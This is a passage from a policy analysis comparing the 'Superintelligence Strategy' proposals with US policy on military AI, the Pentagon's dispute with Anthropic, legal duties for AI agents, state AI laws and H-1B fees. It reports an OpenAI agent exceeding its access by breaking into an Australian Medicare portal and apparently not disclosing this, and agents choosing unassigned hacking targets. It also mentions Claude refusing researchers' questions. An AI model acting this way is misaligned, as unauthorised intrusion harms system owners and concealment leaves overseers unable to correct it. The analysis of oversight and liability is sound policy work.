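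The directive and the Strategy differ on larger attacks. The directive focuses on whether a weapon is autonomous, while the Strategy focuses on how much an attack could escalate a conflict. An ordinary missile can escalate a conflict as easily as an autonomous one. If an AI system recommended striking an air base in mainland China and an officer approved the strike in seconds, the missile might not need any special review under the directive.

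The safeguards for human control are clearest for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision on nuclear weapons. For severe conventional attacks, the safeguard is mostly the custom that presidents and defense secretaries make those decisions personally. Their judgment can stop an attack, as in June 2019, when Trump called off a strike on Iran shortly before it was due to begin. Iran had shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump thought the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

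Directive 3000.09 still applied in early 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cited the 2023 version, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement since. The directive is now less secure. In his January memo, Hegseth didn't mention it but ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. The directive isn't a statute, so he could rewrite it without Congress, and the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify its defense committees within 30 days of any change, though the public might not find out until later.

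### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to control such weapons. In February, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

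On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts. In August a federal judge in California found that he had used one of them for "unlawful retaliation" against the company, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

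The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the first law requires a hostile motive and that the appeals judges did not object to the finding that Anthropic lacked one. The majority held that the second law requires only a reasonable fear of harm, while the dissenting judge thought it also required malicious intent.

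As evidence, the Pentagon said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model stopped following instructions during an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

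Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

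Neither court had to decide whether an autonomous weapon needs human approval. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a commander shouldn't discover a supplier's objections in the middle of a battle. The Strategy expects governments, not companies, to set limits on military force, so the Pentagon didn't reject one of the Strategy's safeguards by dropping Anthropic. But it did remove the company's limits as a second check while the government's own limits were open to revision. "Any lawful use" terms restrict the military only as much as the law does, and American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons.

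The decision also somewhat slowed the Pentagon's adoption of commercial AI. Hegseth wanted the best commercial models within a month of release, but then excluded one of the leading American developers. In this case, he cared more about keeping control over how the armed forces use AI than about having every good model.

### Cyber offense

The Strategy also recommends that armed forces use AI in cyberattacks, under the same rule on human approval. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to hack faster and more cheaply than people can, which could greatly expand what a military can attack.

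The Action Plan acknowledges that AI will be useful for both offense and defense, but its recommendations are all defensive. The Department of Homeland Security would run a center where operators of critical infrastructure share information about AI threats. The department would also advise companies on weaknesses in AI systems, and agencies would tell companies about the flaws they already know of. These measures would help a water company with a small budget far more than Cyber Command, the military's main hacking force.

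Other documents set out public policy on cyber offense. The budget law Congress passed in July 2025 includes $1 billion for offensive cyber operations and $250 million for AI at Cyber Command. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the White House promises to use offensive as well as defensive operations against adversaries. None of the seven projects in Hegseth's January memo is openly a cyber program, but the memo has a classified annex with further initiatives. Judging by the funding and stated aims, Washington is adopting this proposal, but outsiders can't tell how much progress it has made.

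The safeguard is even harder to assess because the detailed rules on who may approve a cyberattack are secret. They may strictly require human approval, but nobody outside the government can check. The main public check is a law that requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. The law helps with accountability, but it can't stop an escalation, because by the time Congress is notified, the attack has happened and the other side may have responded.

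The severity of a cyberattack is also hard to judge in advance. An officer approving a missile strike has a fair idea of what it will destroy, but malicious software can spread to a hospital that no one intended to hit. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents chose targets nobody had assigned them, is a warning that AI could make this worse. A sensible version of the Strategy's rule would therefore require human approval before an AI system moves beyond its original target, as well as for attacks that look serious from the start.

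### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth responds to these worries in the Department of War memo by telling the military to accept "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't always do what their users intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. In a January speech described in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers to testing, contracting and approval as "operational risks". Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, believes it has used too little AI in the past. They think the rollout is changing who holds decision-making authority, as well as how fast the department works.

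Much of this is persuasive. The Pentagon has long bought good technology late, and soldiers without drones would be at a severe disadvantage against an army with plenty of them. The Strategy's tank example also supports Hegseth on this point.

But the argument mixes up the months or years it takes to get a system to the troops with the minutes a commander spends deciding whether to use it. Hegseth's evidence is nearly all about delays in fielding systems, while the Strategy's main safeguard affects only the commander's decision, and only for a small number of attacks. The Pentagon could buy 200,000 drones, give every headquarters the newest AI model, and still require a named person to approve any strike on Chinese territory.

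Decision time matters when missiles are incoming, but the Strategy would leave engagements such as shooting them down to machines. A rival that lets AI approve its major attacks poses a harder problem because it can strike first. An American commander who waited for human approval might then lose aircraft or ships that a faster response could have saved. The Strategy accepts that risk because a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could do far more harm.

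Cutting back on testing is harder to defend, because it affects whether a system works. An untested model that reaches troops in 30 days gives them little advantage if it identifies the wrong targets. Hegseth's memo accepts some failure, on the theory that early mistakes speed up learning. This works well for small drones on a test range in Colorado, where a failure costs a few thousand dollars, but much less well for software that advises a commander during a crisis.

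The Pentagon could test whether human approval is still a meaningful check before a war by planting false targets in its exercises and seeing whether officers using AI catch most of them. If the officers approve nearly all of the false targets, their approval is only a formality.

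## Legal duties for AI agents and federal action against state AI laws

Civilians will use far more AI agents than armies will, and those agents can also cause harm that nobody told them to cause. The Strategy proposes a short list of legal duties for them. The federal government hasn't written any of these duties into law and has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI, including one state whose law came fairly close to the first duty on the list.

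### The proposed duties

Hendrycks and colleagues base AI agents' duties on law that already governs people. An agent would owe the public reasonable care, the caution a reasonable person would show in the same situation. It would have to avoid foreseeable harm the law already recognizes, such as a crime or a tort (a civil wrong the victim can sue over). Merely offending someone wouldn't count. What is reasonable depends on the setting, so an agent could discuss weapons materials in detail with a verified professional but not with a stranger.

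An agent also couldn't state anything it knew to be false. The law lets humans lie in most situations, but agents would have to meet something like the standard for perjury and fraud even in casual conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues think free speech matters less here because the speaker is software. Agents could still exaggerate a little, as salespeople do, or decline to answer.

The last duty is to the principal, the person or company the agent works for. The agent would have to be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest, and tell the principal enough for informed consent. An agent selling a used car could call it a great buy and keep secret the lowest price its principal would accept, but it couldn't invent a second bidder, stay silent about brakes likely to fail, or steer the sale to a dealer paying the agent's developer.

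None of this helps a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. Each agent would therefore carry an identifier that leads to a legal entity with humans behind it, which excludes a company run entirely by other agents. Agents would refuse to do business with any agent that lacked an identifier. Private firms would do much of the policing. Insurers would take on the liability of users and developers, "action firewalls" would filter what agents try to do, and other services would offer human review, keep records of agents' past conduct, or hold collateral.

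Under Superintelligence Strategy, AI agents would have legal duties but no rights for the foreseeable future. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a developer can copy an agent in seconds, so agents with votes or property could soon outnumber people, and that the rights would be hard to take back. American law already gives AI agents no rights by default, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

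The Strategy counts all this as competitiveness partly because it aims to avoid heavier rules, which it argues would weaken the economy and so national security. It would set a few minimum duties and leave an agent's other traits, such as its speed or sense of humor, to the market. It rejects "sanctimonious" AI that refuses anything possibly harmful or offensive. The duty to the principal is also its response to the gradual erosion of human control, since people can overrule an agent only if they know what it is doing.

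The case for legal duties is also commercial. A company will hesitate to let its agent sign contracts with a stranger's agent if it can't sue anyone when the deal goes wrong. That would add to the distrust that the Action Plan blames for slow adoption.

### Acts without intentions

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. Someone who takes a stranger's suitcase believing it is his own, for example, is not a thief. Courts have no settled way to decide what an AI agent intended, or whether it intended anything. Superintelligence Strategy proposes setting that question aside and making sure that agents don't carry out the acts the law exists to prevent.

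This approach works well for reasonable care, because courts already judge defendants by what a careful person would have done, not by what they were thinking. It works less well for the duty not to lie, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Superintelligence Strategy replies that developers can test AI for lying more easily than anyone can test humans. In March 2025, Hendrycks's center and Scale AI released a test called MASK, which asks a model a question neutrally and then asks again under pressure to give a false answer. A contradiction is decent evidence of a lie. The method would be harder to use in court for something an agent said once, months earlier, especially if the developer had since replaced the model.

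The proposal also doesn't specify who is liable when an agent breaches its duty. An agent has no money and can't go to prison, so someone else has to be liable. That could be the developer that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or the customer who gave the instructions. Elsewhere, the Strategy would presume developers partly responsible when someone misuses their AI to cause great harm, but it gives no similar rule for an agent that breaks the law when nobody asked it to.

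### The campaign against state laws

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Three weeks later, America's AI Action Plan proposed using federal money instead. Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and give less if the rules might make the money less effective. The plan also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, revisit its past orders and check whether investigations it began under Biden rely on theories of liability that burden AI innovation.

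The FTC followed this advice in December 2025, when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews. The original complaint alleged that the reviews contained details that users hadn't supplied and that were almost certainly false. The commission now said that the complaint was legally flawed and that the order burdened innovation. The Strategy's duties would make it hard for an agent to write such a review, so in this case federal policy moved away from those duties.

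Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). These funds pay for things other than building networks.

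An executive order can't override a state law by itself, though a federal statute or a valid agency rule can. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this objection to each federal action. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement treating laws like Colorado's AI Act as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. A policy statement only gives the agency's view, and a court could disagree.

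Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law. This was an odd target by July because the state had already replaced the law. The 2024 act would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it, as did the Justice Department. Colorado gave in before any court ruled, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices.

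The Justice Department also backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In October the department folded the task force into a new one on "super intelligence", which took over its staff and open matters (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). Suing states is still part of the new group's job, but most of its work concerns criminals and foreign states that misuse AI.

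A White House letter may have had as much effect as the lawsuits. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters still chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

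### What Congress might do

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded in June with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on developers of the most advanced models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected.

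The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July, is much narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas, and would set federal duties instead: openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to give a licensed outside verifier access to their records at any time.

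On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce the new one in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. A federal law that simply overrides state rules now looks unlikely, though Trump could veto a bill he thought too strict.

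### One national rule or fifty

Companies that operate nationwide have a real complaint about conflicting laws. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He expects small businesses to suffer most, and some services to leave states where compliance is too hard.

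His group's numbers are less convincing. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that state laws slow adoption a great deal.

The usual objection to overriding state AI laws is that Congress would be removing rules without replacing them. This was a fair criticism of the 2025 moratorium, which included no federal safety standard. It applies much less to the FRONTIER Act, which sets its own requirements in each area it takes over from the states. Fiefia accepts federal control over catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also dislikes temporary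 freezes on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Some state officials also want a federal role in AI regulation. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive AI framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would do little about the patchwork of state laws Schruers describes. It would unify the rules for a few companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which can afford to file similar reports in several states. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, and a small company is more likely to face conflicting demands there. The stronger reason for federal rules on the biggest developers is that judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes classified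 knowledge that the California and New York governments don't have.

### The nearest American equivalents

Federal work on agent identity began in February 2026, when NIST published a paper on identifying AI agents and controlling what they may access. NIST's CAISI started an initiative on agent standards the same month. The paper mainly concerns agents inside an organization, where the employer wants to know which agent did what and who authorized it. The Strategy's identifier would also let an outsider trace an agent to its owner. NIST's standards could provide the technical basis for that, but companies would not have to follow them.

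The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. This would give developers a reason to build careful agents without requiring proof of what an agent intended. But the bill covers how companies make products, and it doesn't include a duty of loyalty or a ban on lying.

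California's AB 316 is the state law that bears most directly on agents. Since January 2026, it has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in court by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. An older California law forbids using a bot to trick people into thinking it is human to sell them something or influence their vote. That is close to part of the duty not to lie, but it applies only if a person intended to deceive.

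The state laws on advanced models mostly require transparency. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 1 January 2027. Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related statute.

SB 53 shares one idea with the Strategy. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The AI's intention doesn't matter under this definition. But the definition covers only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the developer's duty is to assess the risk and publish its plans.

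| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it does about agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on agent identity | Voluntary, still in development | Helps organizations identify and limit their own agents |
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Would let victims sue over defective AI products, including agents |
| California AB 316 | In force | Removes "the AI did it" as a defense |
| California SB 53 | In force | Transparency and incident reports from developers |
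| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency and incident reports from developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed, under revision | Would add audits and outside verifiers to similar duties |

Federal action so far rates "partly adopted" for identifiers and "not addressed" for the three duties. The Justice Department's lawsuit over a Colorado law built on reasonable care gives some grounds for "reversed" instead. But that law put its duty on companies and covered only discrimination, so it would not have applied to an agent that hacked a website or lied to a customer.

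### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

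OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

Reasonable care would have ruled this out. A human research assistant who can't find a table is expected to look elsewhere or ask for it, and most would know that breaking into a government server is a crime. The agent should have stopped when it found that the first institute's data was closed to it.

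The duty not to lie adds little, because nothing published so far suggests that the agent made a false statement to anyone. The duty of loyalty wouldn't have stopped the break-in either, because the agent was doing what its principal, OpenAI, had asked, but too zealously. The duty to keep the principal informed, however, would have required the agent to report how it got the data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs, so either the agent never reported the break-in or nobody read the report.

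An identifier would have helped only if OpenAI's own systems had attached it to everything the agent sent, since an agent that ignores one restriction may also ignore a requirement to identify itself. Even then, Services Australia would have had to notice the traffic, and it didn't. An action firewall looks more useful because it could have blocked the commands before they reached the portal, or held them until a person at OpenAI approved them.

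Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, was angry about the delay. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That was 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. The company emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff found the message a day and a half later. Another week passed before the prime minister's office heard. The Strategy's duties don't clearly cover such a delay in notifying the victim. Its duty to disclose is owed to the agent's principal, and nothing in its list expressly requires the principal to warn the victim.

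If the portal had belonged to the American Medicare program, prosecutors would need to find a person at OpenAI who had intended the break-in. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The law lets some victims sue, but only over a violation, and it bars suits for negligent software design.

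An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require intent, and if California law applied, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from blaming the agent. The government would still have to show that OpenAI had been careless and that there was a loss courts compensate. Courts are often reluctant to award damages when the only loss is money spent on an investigation. The AI LEAD Act might not help, since product liability normally concerns products a company supplies to others, and OpenAI was using this agent internally.

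State attorneys general can also sue under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. A claim like this depends on what a company told the public, so it could apply to a developer that had exaggerated its control over its agents, but not to one that had promised nothing.

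OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to tell an American victim any sooner. State breach notification laws generally apply when someone obtains personal information, and OpenAI found no sign of that. SB 53 requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a reportable incident, and the Act's summary doesn't mention injury, but reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who had asked for them. The White House's September accord with AI companies is voluntary, so a victim couldn't enforce it.

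Requiring developers to warn the owner of any system their agents break into would close this gap with little burden. Under a 15-day limit, as in Fiefia's bill, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The rule wouldn't have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. To record it sooner, the company would have had to monitor its agents while they were running.

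## Immigration of AI scientists and the $100,000 H-1B fee

Superintelligence Strategy proposes reliable visas for AI scientists, handled separately from the rest of immigration policy. As a precedent, it cites the Manhattan Project, which relied heavily on immigrant scientists. In September 2025, President Trump moved in the opposite direction by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas for skilled workers, with no general exception for AI research. Courts have blocked the fee since June 2026. The administration has appealed, extended the fee for a year, and proposed a second fee that would probably affect more AI scientists than the first.

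### The survey behind the proposal

The Strategy's main evidence is that 60% of non-citizen AI PhDs working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. The figure comes from CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, whose summary describes the problems as "difficulties", without the word "significant". The Strategy calls the survey recent, but it dates from 2020. CSET surveyed a few hundred people who had recently finished AI doctorates at leading American universities, so the results don't cover anyone who trained abroad and then tried to move to America, even though Trump's fee mainly affects people hired from abroad.

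About 60% of the non-citizens working in the United States reported difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12% of those working in other countries. Of those who had trouble with the American system, 77% said it made them more likely to leave, or about 46% of all non-citizens working there. Among those with difficulties, 44% blamed a spouse's or relative's visa problem, so the Strategy's proposal would not fix everything if it improved visas only for the scientists themselves.

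A higher likelihood of leaving also doesn't mean that most scientists will leave. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* cites data showing that 87% of international students who finished computer science PhDs in 2017 intended to stay, and that at least 65% of every graduating class since 2000 had stayed. America apparently kept most of these scientists despite its immigration system, presumably because the jobs were good. These figures predate Trump's second term.

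The Action Plan contains no visa proposal. It proposes teaching AI skills to Americans and retraining those who lose their jobs. A smaller proposal is a hackathon in which "the best and brightest from U.S. academia" would look for weaknesses in AI systems. An earlier CSET study, which used career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates, found that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs came from abroad. Many of the people invited to the hackathon would need visas to stay and work in the United States afterward.

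### Who has to pay

An H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign worker for up to six years in a job that normally requires a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year under the main cap and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities, as Legit.ng's *US fills all 85,000 slots allocated to 1 visa type for foreigners* explains. Companies register candidates for a lottery, but universities and nonprofit research organizations can hire outside the cap.

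Trump's Proclamation 10973, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), barred new H-1B workers from entering the country after 21 September 2025 unless the employer paid $100,000 with the petition. It was due to expire after twelve months, but on 18 September 2026 Trump extended it to 21 September 2027. At first, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the payment as annual. The White House said the next day that employers would pay only once, but by then several companies had told staff abroad to fly back immediately. The policy did not provide the reliable pathway the Strategy proposed.

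Whether an employer owes the fee depends mainly on where the worker is. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*, an employer pays for someone outside the United States who has no valid H-1B visa, but not for someone already in the country who changes from another visa. A San Francisco company therefore doesn't pay it when it hires a foreign student who has just finished a PhD at Stanford. Such students are a significant source of new H-1B workers, according to Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues*.

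The Secretary of Homeland Security can also exempt a worker, or all workers at a company or in an industry, if hiring them serves the national interest and poses no threat to security or welfare. Guidance from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) requires employers to file proof of payment or of an exception with their petitions (*Presidential Proclamation on Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). USCIS expected these exceptions to be extraordinarily rare.

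Sources conflict on whether universities must pay the fee. Mondaq's *H-1B Program Update* lists petitions outside the cap, such as those from universities, as exempt, but the proclamation contains no such exemption. The Association of American Universities evidently thought its members would have to pay, since it joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in suing.

### A new PhD at three employers

Suppose a university, a startup and a leading AI company each want to hire a new PhD who lives in Toronto. The pay figures below are round assumptions, and the last one includes stock.

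| Employer | Assumed first-year pay | $100,000 fee as a share of pay | The same hire, already studying in the US | The second fee, proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, for a postdoctoral researcher | $70,000 | 143% | No fee | Doesn't apply |
| Startup | $180,000 | 56% | No fee | 57% of pay, wherever the hire lives |
| Leading AI company | $500,000 | 20% | No fee | 21% of pay, wherever the hire lives |

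USCIS usually approves an H-1B for three years at first, so it may be fairer to spread the fee over those years. That is still about $33,000 a year, nearly half of the postdoc's pay but only 7% of what the AI company spends on its researcher. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and the fee would be negligible compared with those.

The fee therefore hinders universities, which train the leading AI employers' future staff, more than it hinders those employers. Both can avoid it by using other visas that don't carry the fee. Universities can bring in many postdocs on J-1 exchange visas, though some J-1 holders have to go home for two years afterward. A scientist with a strong record can apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap. A startup that wants to hire a promising graduate with only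 two published papers has fewer options.

### Three courts and a second fee

The first ruling, on 23 December 2025, favored Trump. A district judge in Washington, D.C., held that immigration law gives the President broad power to restrict entry, and that it wasn't her job to decide how the fee would affect employers or the economy (Higher Ed Dive, *Trump can order employers to pay extra H-1B fee, court holds*). The Chamber and the universities appealed. In September 2026 the Chamber told the appeals court that the fee's extension confirmed the need for relief (Eakin, 2026, *Chamber Says H-1B Fee Renewal Requires Court Relief*).

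In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the steps agencies had taken to collect the fee. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reported that an appeals court in Boston refused on 24 July to pause that ruling. According to Mehta (2026), in *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, the government hadn't shown it was likely to prove it had legal authority for the charge. At the end of September a judge in California blocked the extension too, because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking process.

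By late October USCIS had begun approving petitions without the fee, though some had taken longer than the 15 business days guaranteed to employers who pay extra (Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*). USCIS says it will collect the fee if the orders are lifted (Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*), so employers hiring from abroad have to plan for either outcome.

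The second fee is an attempt to get a similar result by a different legal route. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap. The department is using the ordinary rulemaking process, which answers the California judge's objection, and it justifies the charge as recovering part of the government's spending on the immigration system. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year.

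The second fee would be worse for AI scientists because it would also cover foreign students already in the country. A startup that hires a foreign Stanford graduate pays nothing extra under the proclamation, but would pay $103,265 under the proposal. The proposal also ties AI research to the rest of immigration policy, since a company's fee for hiring a machine learning researcher could help pay for border officers at Customs and Border Protection, one of the agencies whose work the proposal describes.

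### A lottery that favors high salaries

In December 2025 Homeland Security replaced the random H-1B lottery with one weighted by pay, which may help some AI scientists. The Labor Department sorts salaries for each occupation and area into four levels. A candidate at the top level gets four entries in the lottery, the next level gets three, and so on down to one.

A well-paid researcher at a large AI company should do very well under this system, but one whose startup offers a modest salary and a lot of stock may not, because stock generally doesn't count toward the wage level. The levels also compare pay within an occupation, so they don't measure the value of the work to the country.

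The Labor Department may soon raise the wage levels. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026) reported that the department's rule had reached final White House review in November. Under the version proposed in March, the lowest salary allowed would rise from the 17th percentile for the occupation and area to the 34th, and the top level would start at the 88th percentile, up from the 67th. A researcher paid at the 68th percentile would have two lottery entries instead of the current four.

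### Students, layoffs and the gold card

Foreign students are the largest source of new AI scientists for American employers, and the administration has also tried to tighten their visa rules. Students can currently stay as long as they keep up with their program. A rule due to take effect on 15 September 2026 would have limited most stays to four years at a time, according to Pabian Law (2026), but a federal court blocked it the day before. Many PhDs take five or six years, so those students would have had to apply for an extension before finishing.

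Policy on Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 of them.

In September 2026 Trump also ordered officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs when they review its H-1B petitions. This could easily count against AI companies, since a large one may lay off sales staff in the same month that it hires researchers. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the September measures as further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners.

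The "gold card", which Trump created on the same day as the original fee, offers permanent residence to a foreigner who gives the government $1 million, or whose employer gives $2 million. Officials treat the gift as evidence of extraordinary ability or of a benefit to the country. A leading AI scientist could already apply for permanent residence on those grounds without the gift. The card is most useful to a rich applicant with a modest professional record, rather than to the people the Strategy's immigration proposal is meant to attract.

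### What the application figures show

The administration's own figures are the best available evidence on the first year. Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026) reports the main ones:

- Employers had paid the fee for more than 700 petitions.
- The largest IT staffing and outsourcing companies cut their lottery registrations from 24,946 to 2,055.
- Requests for workers who would collect their visas abroad fell by nearly 97% between the lotteries for fiscal years 2025 and 2027.
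- The share of registrants with at least a master's degree from an American university rose from 45.1% to 66.1% in a year.

Total registrations fell by nearly 40%, which Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) attributes to the weighted lottery. The White House credits both the lottery and the fee. Both first applied in the same season, so the totals don't show how much each contributed. Registrations had also fallen by 26.9% the year before, when neither existed, partly because USCIS had stopped employers from improving a candidate's odds with multiple entries.

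The drop in requests from abroad is the best evidence that the fee itself had an effect, because the weighted lottery doesn't consider where a candidate lives. But the new lottery would have discouraged some of those requests even without the fee, because outsourcing companies pay relatively low salaries and bring in many workers from abroad.

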